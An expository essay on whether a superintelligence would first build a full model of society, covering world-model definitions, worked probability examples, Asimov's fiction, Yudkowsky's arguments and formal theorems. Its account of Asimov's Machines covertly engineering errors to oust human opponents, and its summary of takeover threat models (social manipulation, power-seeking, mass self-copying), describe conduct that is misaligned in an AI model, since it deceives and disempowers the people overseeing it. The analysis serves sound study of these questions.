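# Superintelligence and the modelling of human society

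## What it would mean to model a society

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In some accounts, such a system would first use the record of human civilisation (archives, prices, laws, maps, messages) as data to build a full model of people, institutions and resource flows, meaning the movement of goods, money, energy and labour between people, firms and places. It would then act, and people would have little chance of surprising it.

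That statement makes three claims. The first is that modelling comes before large-scale action. The second is that the system would have a single model of the whole society and its resource flows, not just a set of models made for particular tasks. The third is that having this model would give the system more power to steer events than people could match.

A superintelligence might build a complete model of society, build it before acting, and gain a lot from having it. Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A system might study only ports and grain contracts before acting on them, in which case the model would come first but be incomplete. It might complete its model only after a decade of running half the economy, because it learned by running things. Or it might have a superb model of the whole society and still gain little, much as a seismologist who understood a fault perfectly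 could not stop an earthquake. Evidence about one of these may also have little bearing on another. For example, how well AI systems forecast elections is relevant to whether a model could be complete, but hardly at all to whether it would come before action.

### What counts as a world model

All three claims depend on the word "model", which has its most precise meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system (the "agent") learns by acting and observing the results. The transition function P(s' | s, a) gives the probability that the environment moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of this function whose error stays within a fixed bound.

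A bakery with two states is enough to show how this works. It either has enough flour or is short of it, and each day the baker either orders flour or waits.

| Today | Action | Stocked tomorrow | Short tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocked | Order | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Stocked | Wait | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Short | Order | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Short | Wait | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Those four rows are the whole transition function. Each covers one day, but they can be chained to predict the results of longer plans, because the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Suppose the store is stocked and the baker waits twice. The chance of having flour after two days is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.40. If the baker waits and then orders, it is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.89. Ordering first and then waiting gives only 0.575, so a baker who can place only one order should place it on the second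 day.

Now suppose an apprentice has learned the table from a few weeks of watching and believes that a stocked store stays stocked after a day's waiting with probability 0.70, when the true probability is 0.60. The apprentice then forecasts a 0.52 probability that the store will be stocked after two days of waiting, when the true probability is 0.40, so the error grows from 0.10 to 0.12.

Many things called "world models" are not models in this sense. One looser use of the term covers any internal representation of the present state. The usual example is Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on the moves of Othello games. According to *From Tokens to States* (2026), a linear readout of the model's internal activity recovers the full board with more than 99% accuracy. But representing where the pieces are is not the same as predicting what a move would do to them, and Richens and colleagues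 distinguish their definition from this usage.

The term "world model" is also used for video generators. These systems may produce a convincing street scene but offer no way to find out what would have happened if the driver had braked. Régis Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, written for the French data protection regulator's research lab, argues that generators such as Sora are not world models because their videos are fixed and a user cannot try an alternative action.

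Surveys have not settled on a definition of a world model. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the literature into work on understanding the world's present state and mechanisms and work on predicting its future. A later survey, *World Models* (2026), still finds no universally accepted definition, and proposes separating "predictive world models", which forecast states conditional on actions, from "generative world simulators", which produce realistic sensory data. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stays close to reinforcement learning, in which a model takes a current state and an action and outputs the next state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhihui Zhu, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps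 with understanding, prediction or decisions. A system planning to act on a society needs to know what its actions would do, so the narrower definition, based on states and actions, is the one that matters.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and use it to try out alternatives before committing to one. His mechanical example was Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers look nothing like the sea but combine oscillations to track the water level. Craik thought a model need only work like its object "in the aspects under consideration at any moment", and that every model would break down somewhere.

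AI researchers took up the idea of a world model, dropped it and later returned to it. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the early history from SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that answered questions about a handmade world of toy blocks, to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had decided by the late 1980s that the world was its own best model. Around 1990, Richard Sutton's Dyna design and Jürgen Schmidhuber's early work gave learning agents a predictive model to practise on.

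The term's current popularity dates from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). Their agent had three parts. One compressed each video frame into a short code, another predicted the next code from the current one and the agent's action, and a small controller with 867 parameters chose the action. In a car-racing game, a controller that saw only the code for the current frame averaged 632 points and wobbled on corners. When it could also use the predictive part, it averaged 906, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. A slightly larger controller without the predictive part reached 788, so not all of the gap comes from prediction. They also trained a controller for a shooting game entirely inside the model's simulation of the game, and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, it then worked in the real game without further training.

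Ha and Schmidhuber open with a remark by Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics: "Nobody in his head imagines all the world, government or country." People select some concepts and relationships and use those to represent the real system. The dispute over completeness is largely about whether a superintelligence would have to do the same.

### Explicit and implicit models

The predictive part of the 2018 agent is an explicit world model, meaning that its designers built it as a separate component that anyone can run on its own. An implicit world model is one that nobody built separately but that an investigator can recover from a system's behaviour or internal activity. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses both kinds of evidence to study language models that write plans. It fits simple linear classifiers to the models' internal activity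 to test whether that activity contains facts about the state, and it checks the probabilities that the models assign to valid and invalid actions.

The distinction between explicit and implicit models complicates the claim that modelling would come before action. It makes sense to ask whether a system would build an explicit model before it acted, but implicit modelling may have no definite starting point. A system that has learned to negotiate, trade and persuade may already have a lot of social knowledge that nobody chose to give it. Richens and colleagues have proved, for a simplified class of environments, that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model.

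### Forecasting and what-if prediction

The bakery also shows why forecasting what will happen differs from predicting what would happen if one acted. Suppose the baker habitually orders flour on 80% of the days when the store is stocked. A neighbour who records each day whether the store is stocked, but never sees the orders, will find that a stocked store is stocked again the next day 88% of the time (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60). This is an accurate forecast, but if the baker asks what would happen on a day without an order, the correct answer is 60%. The 88% figure averages over days with and without orders, so it is reliable only while the baker keeps ordering at the same rate.

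Chu and colleagues use this difference to define levels of capability. A "predictor" gets the next step right under familiar conditions. A "simulator" must stay coherent over many steps, respond stably and sensibly when an action is changed, and follow the laws of its domain. A system can be very good at predicting the next step but poor at simulation.

The gap is hard to close with social data because few people can run experiments on a society. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, trained a model on daily prices from Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on future events. The model takes the recent history of a belief (say, the market's probability that a candidate will win) and a news event, and predicts how the belief will move. It can also do this for a hypothetical event. But the prediction is causal only if, given the current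 state of belief, the event did not arise from whatever else was moving the market. Yu and colleagues think this condition holds for scheduled announcements and most outside news, but less well for events that the market itself generates. Where it fails, they treat their model as predictive only. A superintelligence with only the historical record would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale, which is a reason to doubt that payoff follows automatically from completeness.

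### A fuel-price rise in a small town

A social world model is a world model whose states are the beliefs, relations, holdings and institutions of people. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides prediction into two steps. The model first predicts what everyone else will do, given the present state, then predicts the next state from their actions and those of the agent using the model. *SocialDreamer* (2026) splits the state into a physical part and a mental part, and notes that the two do not always change independently.

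A hypothetical town has 3,000 cars and one filling station. The physical part of its state includes the 30,000 litres in the station's tank, the fuel in each car, household savings, the bakery's delivery round and the bus timetable. The mental part includes what drivers expect fuel to cost next month and whether they trust the station's owner. The town's state also includes institutions, such as the council's budget rules and the bakery's contracts.

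One morning the wholesale fuel price jumps, and the station raises its price from €1.50 to €1.80 a litre. Nobody in town chose this, so it enters the model as an outside event, not an action. A household that burns 100 litres a month now pays €30 more. If 2,000 households do so and nobody drives less, €60,000 a month that might have gone to local shops leaves town instead. But some people do drive less. A hospital cleaner from the next valley drops her shortest shift because fuel for the drive takes too much of her pay. The bakery starts delivering every other day. Within weeks, the flows of money, labour and goods have all changed, and each change becomes part of the state from which the next one starts.

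Then a rumour spreads that the station will run dry. On a normal day it sells 8,000 litres, which would leave 22,000 in the tank. But 1,000 worried drivers turn up as well as the usual customers, and take 25 litres each. Demand comes to 33,000 litres, and the tank is empty by evening. The rumour doesn't change the price, the tank or the delivery schedule, so a model that tracked every litre but not what drivers believed would fail to predict the shortage.

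The council considers a limit of 20 litres per car, which would cut the worried drivers' purchases to 20,000 litres and total demand to 28,000, so the station would not run out. But the announcement might convince people that the rumour was true. If 1,500 worried drivers then came instead of 1,000, they would want 30,000 litres between them, and the station would run dry anyway. This is reflexivity: people may change their behaviour because someone has made a prediction about them or acted on one. The council must also decide without knowing what the drivers believe, though it can measure the fuel in the tank.

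To answer the question about the tank, the council needs about three numbers: the fuel in store, ordinary sales, and how many worried drivers each policy would bring out. The cleaner's decision depends on different facts, such as her wage and the bus timetable. A comprehensive model would have to include all these facts for every town, and the links between them. *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (2025) argues for combining the physical and social sides in one model, but concedes that the social side is much less developed.

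Others think it is a mistake to apply the idea to whole societies. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, would allow social world models for small teams, small organisations and narrowly specified institutional processes, where one can list the participants, the rules, the possible interventions and the time horizon. It would not extend the idea without qualification to nations, which it describes as open, reflexive, non-stationary (the rules of change themselves change) and normatively contested. On this account, scale or ambition alone does not make a model of an entire society a world model. This is partly a decision about how to use the term. The paper reserves it for systems that keep an internal state, model its transitions and make testable predictions, and does not prove that a whole-society model could never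 do these things.

### Four positions

One position is to accept all three claims: a superintelligence would map society first, map all of it, and get its power from the map. Another is that there would be no separate mapping stage, because any agent able to act well among people would have acquired the model while learning to do so. A third is that the model could not be complete, because no mind, however able, could predict a society in detail. The last is that a full model is unnecessary, because a system could achieve its goals with partial models made for the task and corrections along the way.

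## The view that a superintelligence would map society first

This view appears more clearly in fiction than in theory. Isaac Asimov wrote the best-known version in the 1940s, though in it human mathematicians do the mapping, not a machine. Most theorists of superintelligence assume that such a system would know a lot about people, but they do not describe a period in which it learns about them before acting.

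### Psychohistory

In Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which first appeared in a magazine between 1942 and 1950, the mathematician Hari Seldon develops a science called psychohistory and uses it to predict the fall of a galactic empire. He also works out a series of later crises, each of which will leave the people facing it only one workable course of action. He finishes this modelling long before most of these events.

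Psychohistory predicts the behaviour of masses, not individuals, so it works only on a very large population. The population must also not know about the predictions. SF Encyclopedia's *Psychohistory* quotes Asimov's reason, which is that people must be unaware of the analysis for their reactions to be "truly random".

The first condition comes from the physics of gases. Siegfried (2006) writes in *A Beautiful Math* that features of society in psychohistory correspond to variables like a gas's temperature and pressure. Nobody can follow one molecule for long, but the pressure stays steady because the molecules' individual deviations cancel out. The same arithmetic applies to people who decide independently. If each person is equally likely to pick either of two parties, the first party's share will typically be about 5 percentage points away from 50% in a group of 100, and about 0.05 points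 away in a group of a million.

The cancelling depends on people choosing independently, though. If a rumour makes everyone 10 percentage points more likely to choose the first party, the party's expected share rises by 10 points in both groups, and adding more people doesn't reduce that shift. Keeping the predictions secret prevents them from influencing everyone at once, but rumours, fashions and wars still can.

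Seldon's model is also much coarser than a comprehensive model of society. In *Psychohistory*, Walter (2025) writes a playful equation for the science, with the state of a society given as a list of quantities such as technological level, average economic output, political stability and population health. Another term stands for the share of society that knows about the model. The list doesn't include local details, such as which port is short of grain.

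*Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels*, an article in the journal *Science Fiction Studies*, points out another assumption, that human reactions to stimuli stay constant. In the novels, twelve thousand years of new technology leave people's motives unchanged. The article also objects that the characters confuse a calculable future with a fixed one. Seldon's plan survives partly because a hidden group of psychologists keeps calculating how events might vary and intervenes when they depart from the plan. When a mutant called the Mule, who can control emotions, disrupts the plan, the psychologists spend decades forcing history back on course. Much of the plan's success therefore comes from intervention, and the stories give little idea of how well the original calculations would have worked alone. Asimov himself had strong doubts about psychohistory. According to SF Encyclopedia, these may have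 influenced his later sequels, which reveal that robots have been secretly overseeing events.

### The Machines that run the economy

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), is closer to the modern idea because its planners are machines. Four giant computers, one for each region of the Earth, direct the world economy. People give them data and follow their instructions, and unemployment and shortages have disappeared. Then small errors appear. World Steel overproduces by 20,000 tons, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule.

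The Machines in the story receive data and gain experience while they run things, with no separate mapping stage. Their knowledge also has gaps. Work on the canal was once short of labour because there were too few women in the neighbourhood, and nobody had thought to give the Machine data about that. An official also describes the buyers who grade cotton by pulling a tuft from a bale, feeling it, listening to it crackle and touching it with their tongues. They can't explain their judgments, and no chemist knows exactly what they are testing, so "we have nothing to feed the Machine". The official thinks the data would probably be simple enough for the Machine if anyone could write them down, so computing power is not the obstacle.

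The robot psychologist Susan Calvin then explains how the Machines deal with people who disobey them. A Machine uses each act of disobedience as data for the next problem, so it can learn how far a particular manager tends to depart from its instructions and adjust later instructions to compensate. For example, if the world needs 100,000 tons of steel and a manager always makes 10% more than the Machine asks for, the Machine can ask for about 90,900. Calvin concludes, though she admits this is a guess, that the Machines are causing the errors deliberately to move their opponents out of important jobs.

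The trick requires what-if prediction, because the Machine has to know how a manager would respond to a different order. It learns this by giving orders and seeing what happens, which a system that only read archives could not do. Calvin also attributes the Machines' strength to their "absolute control of our economy". The Machines have both a very good model and obedient managers, and the story never shows one without the other. If the managers stopped listening altogether, the same model would be much less useful.

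### Inferring a world from a message

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of superintelligence since the early 2000s, made the best known argument that a mind could learn a great deal from very little data. His story *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140. Stars begin to brighten or dim, timed so that one change reaches the Earth each second. Each change gives one bit of information, and the changes stop after 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256), or about seven weeks.

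People first notice that each group of 32 bits differs only slightly from the next, and that the message nearly repeats itself after 512 groups, or 16,384 bits. This suggests a grid of 256 rows with 512 cells each. Researchers later suspect that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. To check that they aren't fitting theories to noise, they show new students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224.

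A second grid arrives ten years later and shows that some of the objects have moved slightly. The third shows how their motion is changing and forces a major revision of the physics, but by the fifth there are almost no surprises. Millennia pass before people recognise tentacled creatures in the pictures, apparently trying to teach them a word for "rock". Psychologists then work out how the creatures might have evolved and how they might think.

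The humans in the story learn physics first and learn about the senders' society very late. They learn about it before taking any large-scale action, but only because they can't reply until a million years later. The plot rules out acting first, so the story gives no reason why a system that could act would choose to wait. Even after contact opens, the humans have to learn about the senders' psychology by talking to them.

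The story also gives far less detail about the senders than about the grids. Readers can follow how someone might infer the grid from the repeating bits, but Yudkowsky reports that the experts built "a strong case" about the senders' psychology and gives few of the steps. The claims about psychology have the least support, although they matter most for modelling a society.

### What one bit can do

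Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. One more bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the probability still spread over the hypotheses. The proof is short if each hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit. Suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of *p* predict a bright star and the rest predict a dim one. The star is bright with probability *p*, which eliminates a share 1 − *p*, and dim with probability 1 − *p*, which eliminates a share *p*. The expected share eliminated is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), which has a maximum of one half when *p* is one half.

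A predictable bit eliminates much less of the probability. If hypotheses holding 90% of the probability make the same prediction about the next star, the expected share eliminated is 18%. If they hold 99%, it is about 2%.

At best, ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, and four million bits one of vastly more. Yudkowsky argues that people who say "there is a limit" tend to imagine one not far above human performance, and that nothing in the mathematics implies a limit that low.

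That is right, but it helps much more with physics than with society. The basic laws of physics fit on a few pages, whereas a description of a society's state would be very long. Recording one yes-or-no fact about each of 8 billion people, such as whether they trust their bank, would take 8 billion bits if the facts were unrelated and evenly split. That is about 1,900 of the story's grids, or roughly 250 years of flickering stars. A good model could use far fewer bits because the facts are related, since people in the same town hear the same news. But it would still need some evidence about each thing that its general laws didn't determine.

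### The falling apple

In the most disputed passage of his story, Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple and would be considering it as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal agrees, in a reply titled *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (titotal, 2023), that the first few frames would be very informative. Two frames of a slightly rotated apple might be enough to suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third could show acceleration. After that, the returns fall quickly. Once a system is confident that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. In terms of the formula above, nearly all the surviving hypotheses predict the same next frame.

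More frames would not fix the main problem, which is that the relevant effects are too small to see in a video of falling apples. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. On video the apples fall side by side without visibly attracting each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory to anyone who doesn't know that there is a planet below. Henry Cavendish detected the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind. The effects of general relativity are even harder to detect. One classic piece of evidence for it was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

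titotal also tricked the reader. The essay includes a picture of an apple and a picture of grass and invites people to think about how a superintelligence might deduce relativity from them. Both are computer graphics, made with software that contained no relativity at all.

The disagreement is partly about what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal takes the passage to mean that the system would give relativity a decently high probability, but concedes that it could mean only that the system would come up with the equations. A defender could add that relativity takes very little code to write down, while a photograph can hold megabytes of data. But a hypothesis that explains the photograph also has to include a camera, an apple, a planet and the light, and a simpler theory of gravity would explain the picture just as well.

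With societies, too, thinking of a hypothesis is much easier than establishing it. Any intelligent reader of the financial news can imagine that a certain bank is secretly insolvent, but finding out requires the bank's real accounts. Archives also contain forged accounts, flattering reports and harvest figures invented to please a ministry, which are the social counterpart of titotal's trick with the pictures. A very capable reader would catch many of these by comparing them with other records, but only if someone had made and kept those records.

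titotal concedes that a real artificial general intelligence would be nowhere near as constrained as the one in the thought experiment. It would have libraries, instruments and people to ask. So the objection does not show that such a system would be ignorant of society. It shows that some facts would stay out of reach until the system, or someone else, went and measured them.

### What later accounts assume

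Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the most influential theoretical treatment, describes six "cognitive superpowers". The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has one of these superpowers only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilisation. A system that was only better than the best human lobbyist would not have the social manipulation superpower.

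At least three of the six (strategizing, social manipulation and economic productivity) would take a lot of knowledge about people and institutions. But Bostrom treats that knowledge as part of a skill, and a system can acquire skills in different orders. According to the guide, a system good at AI research could use that ability to build its own social skills. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a set of notes on the same chapter, quotes Bostrom as saying that such a system could develop abilities like empathy and political acumen "as needed". The guide's sequence of phases puts self-improvement before long-term planning and has no phase for surveying society. Planning on that scale presumably requires a lot of modelling, but Bostrom's account does not require a complete or separate model.

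The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to the idea that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity came with a spectacular increase in what humans could do. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He asks whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse, rather than what people are to mice. The third part of the mapping view, that the model would give the system decisive power, therefore needs its own argument, though Davis's objection does not show that greater intelligence would bring little power.

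Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a narrower requirement called "strategic awareness". A system has it if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. This requirement concerns what the system knows when it plans and leaves open how it learned it. The knowledge required is also much less than a full account of a society.

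*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows an imaginary company that trains a series of systems mainly to write code and do AI research. The systems learn from human text first, so they know a lot about people from the beginning. They become superhuman at coding well before politics, and they never stop to build a model of society first.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also starts from systems that companies have trained on enormous amounts of human writing. A page in the book's online supplement, *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, addresses a related question. It argues that AI systems are easy to copy, so one capable system can quickly become a great many. It also argues that they could rely on infrastructure people have already built, so they would not need to work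 out how to make computers and industrial machines from scratch.

The second part is a reason to doubt that a comprehensive model is needed. Someone who charges a phone doesn't need to know how the electricity grid balances supply and demand, because the engineers who run it handle that. Similarly, a system that used existing supply chains could leave much of the detailed knowledge to the people and software that run them. It would still need to know what the supply chains could provide and how they might fail.

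### The argument at its strongest

None of these theorists sets out the full mapping view, but a good argument for it can be built from what they say. The success of a plan that involves other people depends on what they do, so the plan can only be as good as the model used to predict their behaviour. A superintelligence could quickly read the enormous number of records that human civilisation has left, making as many copies of itself as it needed for the job. It could also make mistakes inside the model with almost no consequences, whereas mistakes in the real world can be damaging or impossible to undo. One model can also serve many plans. It therefore makes sense to build the model first and to make it as complete as possible.

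The point about reading speed is the easiest to accept. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were probably running at once in August 2025. If that many instances split a billion-page archive, each would have 5,000 pages to read and, at a page per second, would finish in under an hour and a half.

Making more copies of an AI does not create more records, so a thousand copies reading the same ledger still have only the evidence in that ledger. They may notice more in it, and a superintelligence would surely notice far more than any human historian. But what Asimov's cotton buyers know is not in any archive, and neither is most of what people have decided not to write down.

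The claim that a plan is only as good as its model holds only where the outcome depends on something the model has to predict. A bidder who must win an auction as cheaply as possible needs a good idea of what the others will pay, but a bidder who has ten times as much money as everyone else, and doesn't mind spending it, can win knowing almost nothing about them. A very powerful system might often be like the rich bidder, in which case it would need a model less as its power grew.

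### What a model is worth before acting

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better someone can expect to do with it than without it. Suppose an AI system can sign a contract to open a grain terminal at a river port. If the farmers upriver switch to the port, the contract pays 100. If they don't, it loses 50. The two outcomes are equally likely. The system can also decline the contract and get nothing.

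Signing without knowing what the farmers will do is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 on average. A system that knew would sign only if they were going to switch, which is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 50 − 25 = 25. The system should buy a perfect study if it costs less than 25, and sign without one if it costs more.

Most studies are imperfect. Suppose one is right 80% of the time, whether or not the farmers will switch. When it predicts that they will, signing is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70 on average. When it predicts that they won't, signing would lose 20 on average, so the system declines. Each prediction occurs half the time, so the expected return is 35. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of accuracy, with made-up costs that rise steeply at the highest levels, as they would if the last few farmers were the hardest to understand.

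| Accuracy of the study | Expected return before cost | Gain over signing blind | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 80% | 35 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 42.5 | 17.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 100% | 50 | 25 | 22 | 3 |

The study with 60% accuracy is worth nothing, even if it is free, because the system would sign regardless of what it predicted. This favours serious modelling, since a small amount may not change any decision. With these costs, the best choice is the 90% study. The perfect study is still better than signing without one, but the last ten points of accuracy cost 15 and add only 7.5 in value.

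The case for modelling is stronger when mistakes are more harmful, but only up to a point. If a failed contract lost 1,000 instead of 50, the system would never sign without knowing the outcome, and perfect knowledge would be worth the full 50. A larger loss would not raise that value, because the system could always decline. If it risked disaster whether or not it acted, it would have no safe option, and good information could be worth much more.

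The best reason to make a model broad is that it can be used repeatedly. If one perfect study of the region's farmers would settle 20 separate contracts like this one, it would be worth 500. A superintelligence with plans in every part of the economy might have millions of decisions to make and might not know in advance which ones, which could justify a very large model. Still, an addition is only worth the effort if it changes some decision. The farmers' taste in music might belong in a complete model of the region, but including it would add no value here unless it affected where they sent their grain.

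Time matters too, even for a system that reads very fast, because some facts about a society only emerge as events unfold. Suppose the study takes a season, and during that season a rival's terminal halves both the possible gain and the possible loss. Perfect knowledge would then bring an expected return of 25, the same as signing at the start without the study, so the study would be worth nothing even if it were free.

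The system might also be able to learn by acting. If it can first sign for a tenth of the grain, see what the farmers do and then decide about the rest, its expected return is 2.5 + 0.5 × 90 = 47.5. That beats a perfect study costing more than 2.5, provided the trial doesn't change how the farmers respond later.

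## The view that capable agents acquire a world model as they learn

On this view, a superintelligence would learn how society works by learning to act in it, without having to map it separately. A system that could run ports, win elections and negotiate treaties would already know a great deal about ports, voters and diplomats, because it could not have become good at those tasks otherwise. An early version of this idea appeared in 1970 in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Since 2025, researchers in reinforcement learning have proved much stronger versions, though their proofs depend on conditions that a human society does not fully meet.

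### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does.

Suppose a caretaker has to keep a school hall at 20°C, which requires the heater to be on full in freezing weather, on half in cold weather and off in mild weather. If the caretaker always picks the right setting, anyone who sees the dial can tell what the weather is like. In this sense, the caretaker's behaviour is a model of the weather.

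The theorem is narrower than the title. An optimal regulator is one that makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and according to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem covers only the simplest of these. Any such regulator must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, which roughly means that it responds to each state of the system in one definite way, though it may respond to several states in the same way.

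The theorem does not cover some good regulators. Suppose the hall stays at 20°C on mild days whether the heater is off or on a very low setting. A caretaker who tosses a coin to choose between the two still keeps the hall at exactly 20°C, but the dial setting no longer depends only on the weather. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, points out that Conant and Ashby exclude such cases as "unnecessarily complex", so they never showed that every good regulator is a model.

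Other regulators satisfy the theorem without containing any useful information. If the hall is so well insulated that the half setting gives 20°C in any weather, the simplest perfect caretaker sets the dial once and ignores the weather, and this also counts as a model. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows only that the regulator must act deterministically, which they do not consider meaningful evidence of a model.

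The original proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. The newer version by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues does not require perfect knowledge and covers every good regulator. It shows that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information comes in. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the system. Neither version shows that a system able to keep an economy steady would know much about it.

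### What a general agent has to do

Richens and colleagues require much more of the agent and reach a much stronger conclusion. They prove that any agent that does well at many different goals, including goals that take many steps, must contain an approximation of the transition function.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its transition probabilities never change, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the agent always sees the full state. The bakery from earlier meets all four conditions.

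A goal can require something to happen now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also form a chain, and the number of sub-goals in the chain is its depth, *n*. Some goals can be met in more than one way. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a broken machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot picks whichever is more likely to work.

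The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, its probability of achieving any goal up to depth *n* must be at least 90% of the best achievable probability. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 45% of the time. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works, how it was trained or whether it plans.

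### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof gives a method for recovering the model by offering the agent either-or goals and watching what it does. In the bakery, a stocked store has a 0.60 probability of staying stocked after a day of waiting. Suppose an observer doesn't know this probability but can set goals for the baker.

The observer describes ten trials. In each, the baker starts with a stocked store, waits a day and sees whether it is still stocked. If it isn't, he restocks before the next trial. He achieves the goal by winning either of two bets. He wins the "low" bet if the store stays stocked in at most *r* of the ten trials, and the "high" bet if it stays stocked in more than *r*. His first action must show which bet he is taking, so he starts by ordering flour if it is the low one and by waiting if it is the high one.

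| *r* | Chance that the low bet pays off | Chance that the high bet pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

A perfect baker takes the high bet when *r* is 5 or less and the low bet when it is 6 or more. The observer can work out from this switch alone that the probability is between about 0.55 and 0.65. With 100 trials, the switch would come at 60, and the range would shrink to about 0.595 to 0.605.

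An imperfect baker's switching point is less exact. With δ = 0.5, he may take any bet that has at least half the chance of the better one, so he could switch at 5, 6 or 7, but not at 4 or 8, where the two bets are too unequal. As the number of trials grows, the possible switching points make up a smaller share of the whole range.

Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole transition function. The baker's choices contain this information even if he has never written down a probability or thought about one. Richens and colleagues note that the proof holds if the agent is good at a set of *n* simple either-or goals, rather than at every goal of depth *n*.

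### How accurate the model must be

If the true probability is *P* and the recovered estimate is *P̂*, the theorem guarantees that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table works this out for a few cases.

| *P* | δ | *n* | Largest possible error | Error as a share of *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5,001 | 0.0105 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4,501 | 0.105 | 21% |
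| 0.001 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.0067 | 670% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 5,001 | 0.00067 | 67% |

Increasing the goal depth a hundredfold reduces the error by a factor of ten. The third row is the most surprising. An agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate on goals thousands of steps deep must still contain a fairly good model, because even a little reliability on such hard goals requires a lot of knowledge.

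The rows for *P* = 0.001 matter most for a society. Suppose an ordinary rumour has a one in a thousand chance of starting a bank run in any given week. An agent that is 90% as good as possible at goals of depth 51 could believe that this never happens, or that it is more than seven times as likely as it really is. To guarantee an error of no more than half the true probability, the depth would have to be nearly 9,000. Richens and colleagues also conclude that an imperfect agent with a limited horizon need only learn a sparse model of the more common transitions.

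So a very capable agent could be wrong about crises without contradicting the theorem. It might know about bank runs for other reasons, such as having read about them, but its competence at ordinary tasks wouldn't guarantee that knowledge.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem establishes nothing useful about agents that pursue only goals of depth one. Richens and colleagues proved separately that no method can recover any information about the size of a transition probability from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals.

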